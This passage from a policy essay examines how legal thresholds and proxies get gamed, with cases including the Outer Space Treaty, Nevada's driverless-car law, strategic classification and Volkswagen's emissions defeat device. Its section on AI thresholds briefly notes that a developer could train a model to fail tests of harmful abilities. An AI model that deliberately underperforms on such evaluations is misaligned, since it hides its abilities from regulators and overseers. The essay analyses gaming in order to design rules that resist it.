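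The dispute was about the invariant as well as the word "orbit". If the treaty was meant to keep nuclear weapons from circling overhead in peacetime, it had not failed, because the Soviet system, like other missiles, would stay on the ground until war broke out. But if the treaty was meant to prevent a surprise attack by way of orbit, it should have covered the system.

McNamara's test fits neither purpose. Suppose the weapon stayed up for a second lap, which Keeny noted it could do. The test would make it unlawful once it completed the first lap. Yet the extra lap would not turn a wartime attack into peacetime stationing or make the attack more of a surprise. McNamara himself said it would give additional warning. Completing a lap therefore changes whether the weapon meets the definition without changing whether it fits the target concept under either purpose.

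The test did have political advantages. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* recounts that State Department officials at first argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits. According to the article, the administration overruled them mainly because it needed Soviet cooperation on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* defends the peacetime reading as the true meaning of Article IV, but adds that this reading also protected American plans for nuclear-armed interceptors, which would enter space only in a war. It dates the start of Soviet development to 1962, so the treaty cannot have inspired the design. Ground Based Space Matters' *The Outer Space Treaty's Constraints on Certain Military Activities* (2023) finds that the two powers' views lean towards treating fractional-orbit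 weapons as lawful, but that this conclusion is arguably still uncertain.

A four-part definition would have made the negotiators choose between the two purposes, and the rest of the definition would have depended on their choice.

| Part | To keep weapons from circling overhead in peacetime | To prevent surprise attack by way of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | No state keeps a nuclear weapon in space | No state has a nuclear weapon that attacks from orbit |
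| Proxy | An object stays in orbit for more than a day, and its owner refuses to let anyone inspect it | A state tests a missile that reaches orbital height and speed and then comes down on a target |
| Known failure modes | A state replaces each weapon after 23 hours | The weapon comes down before completing a circuit; the tests carry no warhead |
| Fallback | A joint commission examines disputed objects | A joint commission examines disputed tests |

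The peacetime version would probably have been impossible to negotiate. *Bombs in orbit?* reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. It also quotes a 1966 warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States could not verify whether an object in orbit carried such a weapon. Nobody could therefore apply the test "carrying nuclear weapons" to a satellite in flight.

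SALT II took the other course in 1979. It prohibited developing, testing or deploying "systems for placing into Earth orbit nuclear weapons", "including fractional orbital missiles". The word "including" made fractional weapons an example of what the general ban covered, so neither side could argue again that a partial orbit did not count. Because the ban applied to "systems", each side could check compliance by watching test flights and launch sites from a distance, without seeing inside a warhead. The treaty also required the Soviets to eliminate 12 of their 18 existing launchers for these weapons within eight months of its taking effect, and allowed them to convert the other six to test ordinary missiles.

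It is hard to say how much the better wording achieved. The United States never ratified SALT II, although each government promised to comply as long as the other did, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website. The Soviets may also have given up little by accepting the ban. McNamara had expected new American radars to detect the weapon from early 1968, which removed most of its military value more than ten years before the ban.

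### Nevada's autonomous vehicles

Nevada's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2011, failed by covering too much. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Justia, *NRS 482A.020*, 2011).

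Automatic emergency braking works without the driver's intervention, so the definition arguably covered any car that had it, even with a person driving. The drafters could have found this problem before the vote. While the bill was still in the legislature, *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (Calo, 2011) called the definition unclear and even circular, and pointed out that the drafters surely did not mean to require testing and certification for a Lexus that could park itself.

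Nevada's records suggest a less dramatic repair than the forced repeal that *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles acted first, saying in *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) that it would interpret "autonomous vehicle" to exclude cars with crash avoidance, parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and several other named systems, unless the car could also perform all the mechanical operations of driving without continuous human monitoring. The legislature followed in 2013 with a new bill, which drew on the department's regulations and on laws that Florida and California had since passed, according to a carmakers' representative in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013).

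The 2013 definition, which appears in Justia's *NRS 482A.025* (2014), lists the same exclusions, but they lapse if any such system, "alone or in combination with any other system", lets the car drive without a person's active control or monitoring. The quoted phrase matters because excluding lane keeping, cruise control or emergency braking is harmless on its own, but a manufacturer could combine them into a car that drives itself.

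The new wording had its own weakness, which showed up in California, where the legal test was also whether a car could drive without "active physical control or monitoring". By 2021 Tesla was letting selected customers try software it called "full self-driving", with instructions to supervise it constantly. Tesla told the state that the software was only a level two system on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, where level two means driver assistance and levels three to five mean automated driving. Under that classification, California's testing rules did not apply.

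Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, agreed that the software worked as driver assistance for now, but argued that Tesla was testing an automated driving system. California's rules for "testing with a driver" assume that someone in the car is supervising, so if supervision exempted a car from the law, those rules would never apply. Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, likewise put the software at level three or four. Tesla's position had some merit, since an attentive driver does make a car safer, but a manufacturer can so easily tell drivers to pay attention that the instruction is a poor basis for a legal category.

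Nevada now uses the SAE scale. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A*, an autonomous vehicle is one with a system "designed to function" at level three, four or five. This settles the status of automatic braking, but a dispute like Tesla's could still arise over what a manufacturer designed its system to do. The scale's text may help. Smith notes that later editions warn against classing a system as driver assistance merely because it needs a supervising driver during road tests, a warning missing from the edition that California's regulations cited. Nevada's statute lets the motor vehicles department approve a new edition, so the definition can be kept up to date.

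### Drafting tools

A purpose clause states the invariant in the law itself. A bare statement of aims helps a court choose between two readings of an unclear word. A stronger clause instructs courts to interpret every provision in a way that serves the stated purpose, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that even judges who normally follow the text strictly would have to obey it. The institute admits that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, although courts have relied on them in some important decisions. A purpose clause would probably have helped with the Outer Space Treaty only if the two governments had been willing to write down which purpose they had in mind.

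Aggregation rules deal with splitting. The explosives law could count together all the stock within 500 metres that one person controls, directly or through other companies. SALT II set a single ceiling of 2,400 for land-based launchers, submarine launchers, heavy bombers and certain air-launched missiles, so a government could not escape the limit by moving weapons from silos to submarines. It also counted launchers by type. If either side had tested one launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted, apart from those reserved for tests and training. This rule was deliberately over-inclusive so that inspectors did not have to establish what each launcher contained. With any aggregation rule, it is hard to decide what belongs together. If the explosives law added up everything in a district, it would catch firms that had nothing to do with each other.

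Drafters cannot list every possible split in advance, so they sometimes add an anti-avoidance clause, which prohibits or disregards arrangements that defeat the rule by means it does not mention. SALT II obliged each side not to circumvent it "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". In the notation above, the clause requires officials to leave D unchanged whenever C has not changed. Tax statutes usually do this more narrowly, by ignoring any step whose main purpose was to reduce the tax. Such clauses need someone with the authority and the will to apply them. The Outer Space Treaty also contained the words "in any other manner", but they had no effect in 1967 because the government best placed to complain had decided not to complain.

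A rebuttable presumption treats a case as covered unless the regulated party proves otherwise. Under the explosives law, officials could presume that two companies sharing a yard and a director were acting together. SALT II presumed that every aircraft of a heavy bomber type was a heavy bomber, unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. Repainting them would not have been enough. A presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information, but it also burdens honest parties, so it works best where proof is easy to provide.

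### Legal certainty

The main objection to purpose clauses and anti-avoidance clauses is that they remove much of the certainty a numerical threshold was supposed to provide. A company that stores 9 tonnes of explosive should be able to read the 10-tonne threshold in the law and know that it needs no licence. If an official can still decide that the company has defeated the law's purpose, then the company, much like Rudy Stanko on the highway in Montana, can't be sure in advance whether it is complying. Vague powers also make selective enforcement easier.

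The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, supports this worry. It criminalises obtaining information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a literal reading would cover people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work against company policy, making hundreds of millions of Americans criminals. Prosecutors brought several cases based on that kind of reading before the courts narrowed the law. One appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

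Anti-avoidance clauses can be much narrower than that. Someone who sets up a second company in the same yard to get under 10 tonnes has planned the arrangement, usually with a lawyer, and is unlikely to be surprised when an official counts the two stocks together. A well-drafted clause would not apply to a company that has always held 9 tonnes. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, introduced in 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and officials must seek an independent panel's opinion before using it. If the clause merely requires the split company to get the licence it would have needed anyway, applying it by mistake does far less harm than a criminal conviction. Regulators can also offer advance rulings to companies that are unsure.

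This reply seems right for arrangements made only to move a number. It is weaker when a company has a genuine business reason for a change that also takes it below the threshold, and weaker still when people disagree about the rule's purpose. In those cases, amending the proxy for the future would be fairer than stretching the clause to cover past conduct.

The wording of statutes has mattered more in the United States since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference. The Court ended it, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, and the Court held that judges must respect such a statute while making sure the agency stays within that power. *Defining Technologies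 of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress must get definitions right in the statute because it can no longer leave the task to agencies.

Nevada's repairs illustrate the difference, although Chevron never governed state law. In 2012 the motor vehicles department announced how it would interpret a term that the legislature had already defined. A federal agency that did this today would have to persuade a judge that its interpretation was the best one. Nevada's current statute expressly allows the department to adopt new editions of the SAE scale, and a federal agency with a similar power would have a much stronger legal position.

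## Which quantities are hardest to manipulate?

Once drafters have settled what a rule is about, they have to choose the number it will use. Whether a firm games that number depends on how much the firm gains by changing it and how much each unit of change costs.

### The manipulation cost model

Suppose a law imposes safety duties on every firm that stores 100 or more units of a dangerous chemical. Escaping the duties saves a firm £10,000, and hiding units by leaving them out of its records costs £500 per unit. A firm with 110 units can get under the threshold for about £5,000 and save £10,000. A firm with 130 units would have to spend about £15,000, so it complies. The break-even point is about 120 units. If hiding a unit costs £5,000 instead of £500, the break-even point falls to about 102.

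In general, if escaping is worth *B*, hiding a unit costs *c* and the threshold is *T*, hiding pays for firms whose true size lies between *T* and

*T* + *B*/*c*.

The value of escaping the duties matters as much as the cost of hiding. If the legislature doubles the duties, escaping is worth 20, and with hiding at 0.5 per unit, every firm up to 140 escapes. A proxy that worked well when firms over the threshold only had to fill in a form may therefore fail if they must undergo an expensive audit.

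If hiding a unit costs every firm the same amount and the regulator knows that amount, the regulator can correct for hiding by lowering the threshold. At a cost of 0.5 per unit, the threshold should be 80. A firm with 100 units would then have to spend 10 to save 10, so it has no reason to hide any, and larger firms have even less. Firms with between 80 and 100 units, which the law was never meant to cover, hide enough to escape it. The law then covers the right firms, but a firm with 99 units spends nearly 10 to stay out of it.

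Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, reverse this example, so that people want to be above the line. Anyone who scores at least 50 out of 100 is qualified, and the burden of raising a score by three points equals the benefit of acceptance. A pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because a person at 49 would gain nothing by reaching it. However, people at 50 and 51 must raise their scores to pass, even though they were already qualified. Braverman and Garg call this waste the "cost of strategy".

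Moving the threshold works only if it can be moved far enough. If hiding a unit cost 0.05, the regulator would have to set the threshold at minus 100. Braverman and Garg imagine judging a person's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the required number has to rise, until the study can't hold that many books.

The correction also fails when hiding stock has a fixed cost. Setting up a second company to hold half the stock might cost 3 in legal fees, whether it holds 10 units or 10,000. Since 3 is less than 10, every firm with stock to split would do it, and lowering the threshold would only make them split it into smaller parts. An aggregation rule is a better remedy in that case.

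### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant reads the rule and changes his features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of changing them. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant correctly on his original features. The paper's example is a school that knows children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

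Hardt and colleagues show that the Jury can often use a simple rule even when applicants have many features. Suppose each combination of features has a price, and moving from one combination to another costs the difference, as going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The best rule is then a single cut-off on the price. If the school accepts children with either 100 books or a piano, and the piano costs more, any family willing to buy enough books to reach 100 will get in, so the school has in effect set its standard at the price of the books. A law that offers several ways to qualify for an exemption has the same weakness, because it is only as strict as the easiest one to meet.

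Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. For example, removing the link to a malicious website makes the message nearly pointless. Their rule classified messages more accurately than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of these losses were substantially wrong. A regulator may therefore benefit from a rough idea of what someone would lose by manipulating each measure.

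Finding a good rule becomes much harder when the difficulty of manipulating the quantities follows no simple pattern. Hardt and colleagues proved that no efficient method can always find a nearly perfect rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve. These theorems concern the worst cases, but they are a reason to prefer a few quantities whose difficulty of manipulation the regulator understands over a long formula.

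### Muddled information

The Jury in this game knows what manipulation costs. Regulators usually don't, and the cost differs from firm to firm. Suppose half the firms that store the chemical have skilled accountants and can hide a unit for 0.5, while the other half pay 5 per unit. The regulator cannot tell which are which. Whatever threshold *T* it chooses, skilled firms can escape it while storing up to *T* + 20 units, and unskilled firms while storing up to *T* + 2.

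| Legal threshold | Skilled firms that wrongly escape | Unskilled firms that the law wrongly covers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | 82 to 100 units |
| 90 | 100 to 110 units | 92 to 100 units |
| 98 | 100 to 118 units | None |

If both kinds of firm are spread evenly across the sizes, every threshold from 80 to 98 produces the same number of mistakes, and moving it changes only who suffers from them. If one kind is more common, the regulator makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the threshold that suits the majority. Braverman and Garg prove a similar result for two equally qualified groups, one of which finds manipulation moderately harder than the other does. The most accurate single threshold is less accurate for the smaller group, whichever group that is.

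A firm that reports 99 units may have 99, or it may have 119 and be good at hiding the other 20. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes such a number as a mixture of a person or firm's "natural action", what they would have done if nobody were judging them, and their "gaming ability". As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the number to more observers can make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if a second agency attaches duties to the chemical reports, firms gain more by hiding units, and the first agency's data may get worse.

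Gaming ability includes skill, money to spend on manipulation, and willingness to cheat. A score that reflects both quality and gaming ability can be especially misleading when the people more willing to cheat also offer lower quality, as may happen with online sellers who buy fake reviews and cut corners on their products.

What should a decision-maker do with a number like this? Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, conclude that it should commit in advance to giving the number less weight than the data seem to justify. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by relevance. It sees only *x*, how relevant a site looks from its text, and gives the site a score of β times *x*, plus a constant. The site's owner responds to the weight β, so that

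*x* = true relevance + β × gaming ability.

Let true relevance and gaming ability be unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Before anyone games the engine, *x* equals true relevance and the best weight is 1. Once owners respond to a weight of β, the weight that best predicts relevance from the new data is 1/(1 + β²). If the engine starts at 1, re-estimating therefore lowers the weight to 0.5. Owners then game less, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The weight keeps swinging until it settles at about 0.68, where re-estimating no longer changes it.

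The value 0.68 is not the best choice. If the engine corrects for the average amount of gaming, Frankel and Kartik's formulas give the following average squared errors.

| Weight on the data | Error because gaming muddles the data | Error because the weight does not fit the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (re-estimates until stable) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
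| 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores the data) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 gives the engine the best fit to data distorted by gaming. Lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit, but owners immediately game less, so the data improve. In this example, most of the benefit comes from accounting for gaming in the first place, and lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 removes only about 9 per cent of the remaining error. Frankel and Kartik show that this last reduction can matter far more under other assumptions.

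However, the engine's operator has to keep the weight at 0.59, as promised. Once owners have adjusted to that weight, 0.74 fits their behaviour best, so the operator will be tempted to switch. Owners who expect the switch will game accordingly. A statute can hold a regulator to the lower weight, but nothing similar restrains competing lenders. Each bank gains by making full use of the credit data, even though the data would be more accurate if all banks relied on it less.

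The result depends on firms gaming to different extents. If they all gamed equally, the engine could subtract that amount and lose nothing. The advice can also reverse. The ability to prepare well for an admissions test may also help a student do well at university, so a college that cares enough about that ability should put more weight on the score. Frankel and Kartik considered only rules in which the score rises in a straight line with the data. They also left out the money that people waste on manipulation, and counting it would strengthen the case for a lower weight.

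Frankel and Kartik suggest that a decision-maker with several measures reduce the weight most on the easiest one to manipulate. A credit score, for instance, should give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to the share of available credit used this month, if the history is harder to change. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, works out how to combine such measures into one score when people differ in their ability to game each one.

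### Gaming and real improvement

A firm can respond to a rule by gaming it or by doing what the rule-maker hoped for. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish the two by their effects. Gaming changes only the decision, while improvement also changes the quality the decision-maker cares about.

Their example is a software company that screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule would produce better engineers. But if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the rule would produce a lot of extra contributions and no extra skill. In both cases the company's records would show that contributors are better engineers, so the company cannot tell from its records alone which kind of rule it has written. The town that sends out framed evacuation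 plans similarly mistakes a sign of careful owners for a cause of safety.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that leads to improvement requires working out what causes what. A program that could take any set of measurements and either return such a rule or establish that none exists could also be used to discover causes. For example, suppose that either hours of staff training directly affect the accident rate or the reverse, but nobody knows which. The program could be given the task of reducing accidents when firms can change only their training. If it returns a rule, training affects accidents. If it establishes that there is no rule, accidents must affect training, perhaps because they prompt firms to train their staff. Repeating this for each pair of linked quantities would reveal the direction of every cause. The program must therefore contain that causal knowledge in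 some form, and a regulator who succeeds at the same task must have it too.

Good rules are still possible despite the proof, because experiments can establish causes. A regulator could introduce a rule in some regions first and compare accidents as well as training hours across regions. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods that learn causes by varying a rule and observing the response, or by comparing the effects of rules already published. Those methods predict a quantity, such as a test score, and do not directly cover rules that sort cases into two groups, as a legal threshold does.

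A proxy that doesn't cause the outcome a regulator cares about can still work if it is hard to fake. Insurance claims do not cause accidents, but a rule that rewards plants for having few claims will make them safer if preventing injuries is cheaper than persuading injured workers not to claim. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical version in which changing the cause and the measure together is easier than changing the measure alone. A regulator therefore has to know how hard a measure is to fake as well as what causes what.

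### Practical tests

Regulators can rarely put a figure on manipulation costs, but some questions help to rank the candidates.

A quantity is harder to manipulate if it is a by-product of something the firm needs anyway. A chemical plant can't run its pumps and refrigeration without electricity, so it can lower its meter reading only by giving up output or buying more efficient equipment, whereas it can lower its number of registered sites by filing a form. However, the relationship between a by-product and the activity it tracks may change over time. If new pumps use half the power, the same meter reading will indicate twice as much chemical.

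A quantity is harder to manipulate when third parties also hold records of it. A firm that understates its purchases, for example, needs its supplier to falsify an invoice too. This makes hiding harder, and probably makes the difficulty more equal between firms, since a clever accountant cannot rewrite another firm's books. Records are most reliable when the other party has no reason to help, or would lose by helping, as a supplier would if it had to hide its own sales. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays offers weaker protection. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim 2023) includes a similar consideration, who can change the data, in a checklist for designing measures. The English hospital ratings would have done badly on this point because the trusts supplied much of the data themselves.

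One test of a quantity is whether faking it costs about as much as really changing it. Suppose a firm with 101 units of the chemical could sell two of them and lose 4 per unit in business. If hiding costs 0.5 per unit, the firm will hide them. If hiding costs 5 per unit, it will sell them, because selling costs 8 and saves 10. The firm still escapes the duties, but it is really below the threshold. A regulator therefore only needs to make faking more expensive than the change it wants, not impossible.

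A manipulation cost that is the same for every firm can be better than one that is higher on average but varies between firms. If hiding a unit cost every firm 1, a threshold of 90 would sort all of them correctly. In the earlier example, no threshold could do this, even though the average cost was 2.75, because half the firms paid 5 and the other half paid 0.5.

Resistance to manipulation matters only for quantities that already track the target concept reasonably well. A chief executive's date of birth is very hard to fake and would pass all these tests, but it is useless as a measure of chemical safety.

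### Criteria for AI thresholds

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discuss how to choose thresholds for laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had requested the report in September 2024. Its default advice is to match the threshold to the aim of the law. If the aim is to spare small businesses, the threshold should be a measure of business size, such as revenue or staff numbers. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, it should be a test of that ability. The report then gives three practical criteria:

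- **Determination time** is when anyone can first know the quantity. A developer can't follow rules about how to select its training data if it learns that they apply only after it has released the model.
- **Measurability** covers how difficult the quantity is to measure and how far people agree on the method.
- **External verifiability** is whether anybody outside the company can check the result. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, with the result that many did nothing to comply.

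The table below applies these criteria to four quantities and adds how hard each one is to fake. The report assesses training compute and test results in some detail. It mentions revenue only briefly and does not assess research spending, although it says monetary cost is hard to compare between developers. The scores for revenue and research spending, and the whole last column, therefore rest on the reasoning in each cell.

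| Quantity | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability | Difficulty of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: developers estimate it before training, for their own budgets | Fairly good: accepted methods exist, but it is unclear what to count when one model learns from another's output | Fair: the operator of the data centre could confirm it, unless that is the developer itself | Fair: chips and electricity leave records, but a developer can move work into stages that the law does not count |
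| Research spending | Fair: budgets come early, audited totals after the year ends | Poor: the same engineer may count as research or as product support, and wages differ between countries | Fair: auditors can check the total, but much depends on how the company classified it | Poor: relabelling an expense costs little |
| Revenue | Poor for a new developer, which may train a powerful model before it sells anything | Good: accounting standards define it | Good: auditors, tax offices and customers hold records | Good: hiding sales would alarm investors, though a company can split itself up |
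| Benchmark results | Poor: final results come only after training | Fair to poor: experts disagree about which tests to trust | Good: outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test | Poor: a developer that wants a low score can train the model to answer badly |

Revenue scores best overall, except on timing, but it is the weakest indicator of how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size for this reason. A fairly small developer can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Revenue is better suited to measuring whether a company can afford to comply.

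Benchmark results come closest to the target concept, but they arrive late and are easy to lower. Developers usually want high scores because customers compare them, so deliberately lowered scores are mainly a risk in tests of harmful abilities, where a high score brings duties and few customers would notice a low one. Outsiders can repeat a test, but they will get the same low score if the developer has trained the model to fail it.

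Training compute falls between the two. It is one of the causes of a model's abilities, so a developer that cuts compute and changes nothing else will usually get a weaker model, which is a real change in the target concept. But the developer may be able to recover the lost ability with a better training method, and the compute figure will not reflect that. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, partly because it predicts risk imperfectly. They suggest that if legislators use it at all, they use it as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

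The manipulation cost model supports this suggestion, up to a point. In the chemical example, if reaching 100 units led only to an inspection worth 1 to avoid, only firms with up to 102 units would hide stock, even at a cost of 0.5 per unit. Using the number only to trigger an inspection is one way to give a manipulable number less weight, as Frankel and Kartik recommend. But a firm that expects to fail the inspection and then face the full duties still gains about 11 by avoiding it. The filter therefore removes most of the incentive to hide for firms that expect to pass, but none of it for the firms the law is mainly meant to regulate. The regulator would do better to set the filter well below the level it considers dangerous, so that those firms would have to hide a lot of stock to avoid inspection.

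## How can tests and scoring be arranged so that gaming does not pay?

Regulators often have little choice about what to measure. To enforce a law on exhaust fumes, for example, they have to measure exhaust fumes. But they can decide where and when to measure, how much to reveal beforehand, how high to set the pass mark and how to combine several results. These choices affect how much effort gaming takes.

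### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a new car may emit. Before 2015, regulators judged new models mainly by a laboratory test in which the car stood on rollers and a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. Manufacturers ran most of these tests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audited their data and repeated some tests.

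From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on, and in normal driving it turned them down. The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but its results did not reflect the car's emissions on the road.

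The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. The emissions limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the cars. The university later identified two of them as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

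| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Result on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hills |

The engineers found no fault codes in any of the cars. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so the road results should have looked better. However, the figures did not prove cheating. The third car also went far over the limit on hills, and the Volkswagen with urea injection stayed within it while cruising on flat motorway. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond the three cars they had tested.

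The EPA and California's regulator spent the following year asking Volkswagen to explain the difference. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software and emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The award for the road study was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

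Europe was already planning to test cars on the road. ICCT (2014) combined data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group on adding a road test to the approval rules. From September 2017, new models had to pass both a laboratory test and a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic, with a portable analyser attached. A car's software cannot easily distinguish such a drive from an ordinary journey.

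The road test came with a looser limit because traffic, weather and portable instruments make its results less repeatable, and because manufacturers wanted time to adapt. At first, the European Union (EU) let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. It cut the multiple to 1.43 for new models in 2020 and to 1.1 from 2023. Roadside measurements in European cities have since shown much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from older diesels that had met the same laboratory limit. Some of that improvement may be due to the scandal itself, which made cheating look far more expensive.

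The road test also has published limits, including ranges of temperature and altitude, and a manufacturer can design a car to keep emissions low only within them. The update that Volkswagen installed in European cars to remove the cheating software kept part of the emission controls fully working only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this temperature window was also a defeat device, and that nothing could justify it if it applied for most of the year.

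### Secrecy, chance, variety and hindsight

Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what the test would be. Manheim discusses four ways to make a measure harder to exploit: keeping it secret, leaving part of it to chance, using several different measures, and choosing the measure after people have acted.

Secrecy works best when everyone knows the goal and only the details of the test are hidden. Pupils who know the syllabus but not the exam questions have to study all of it, but they would have no reason to study if they didn't know the subject either. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA similarly kept its emission limits public but announced that it would add tests for cheating software and refused to tell manufacturers what those tests were. Secrets tend to leak, however, or people work them out from who gets rewarded, so Manheim recommends using a secret measure once and then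 replacing it. Staff who know the hidden details could also sell them.

Random selection lets a regulator publish the whole procedure and keep only the result of the draw secret. Suppose a food factory has ten rooms, and cleaning one costs £1,000. If the inspector always visits the same two rooms, the owner will clean only those. If the inspector draws two of the ten at random, each has a one in five chance of a visit, and the owner will clean all ten as long as the fine for a dirty room is more than £5,000. Random checks can therefore replace a full inspection, but the fine must be larger because each dirty room is less likely to be caught. Some owners with dirty rooms will escape by luck, while others with equally dirty rooms pay a large fine.

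Using several measures helps because a firm has to fake more things, and because it protects work that would otherwise go unmeasured. Even a rough measure of art lessons makes a school less tempted to cancel them in favour of reading and arithmetic. But extra measures add little protection if the same trick works on all of them, as when a pupil who can copy answers in a mathematics exam can also copy them in history.

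Choosing the measure afterwards lets a regulator look for signs of gaming before deciding what to count. Under such a rule, the English health inspectors who found a spike of ambulance arrivals just under eight minutes could have left that figure out of the service's rating. The danger is that officials will choose whichever measure favours their friends or confirms what they already believed. Manheim suggests publishing the full list of measures beforehand and letting the regulator only drop some or change their weights, preferably with an uninvolved third party deciding. Firms then have a reason not to game a measure, because it may be dropped if they do.

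| Strategy | Price in fairness | Price in predictability | Price in money and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Firms with inside information gain an advantage | Firms can't check beforehand whether they will pass | The regulator must keep writing new tests |
| Randomisation | Equally bad firms get different results | Firms know the odds but not the result | Checks are cheaper, but penalties must be larger |
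| Several measures | Small, unless some firms find the measures harder to report | Small, though the rules become more complicated | Each measure needs collecting and checking for gaming |
| Choosing afterwards | Officials can play favourites | Firms learn late what counted | Feedback comes too late to guide that year's work |

These drawbacks matter more in law than in a company's bonus scheme. A court struck down Montana's speed law because drivers could not tell what speed was legal, and it would hardly accept a secret speed limit. It would be much less likely to object if the police did not disclose where they had parked. A legislature can usually reconcile gaming resistance with fair notice by publishing the duty and hiding only when or how officials will check compliance.

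### Hiding the weights

Hiding how much each measure counts is a milder form of secrecy. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how some American law schools responded when a magazine published the exact formula behind its rankings. They admitted fewer full-time students, which raised the average test score, or created jobs for their own graduates. The magazine later signalled that it would reveal less of its method.

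Ederer and colleagues work out when hiding the weights pays. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant wants her manager both to repair leaks and to train staff, and can measure both. The manager finds one task 25 per cent harder, but only he knows which. If he does *a* units of the easier task and *b* of the harder one, the effort costs him

½(*a* + 1.25*b*)².
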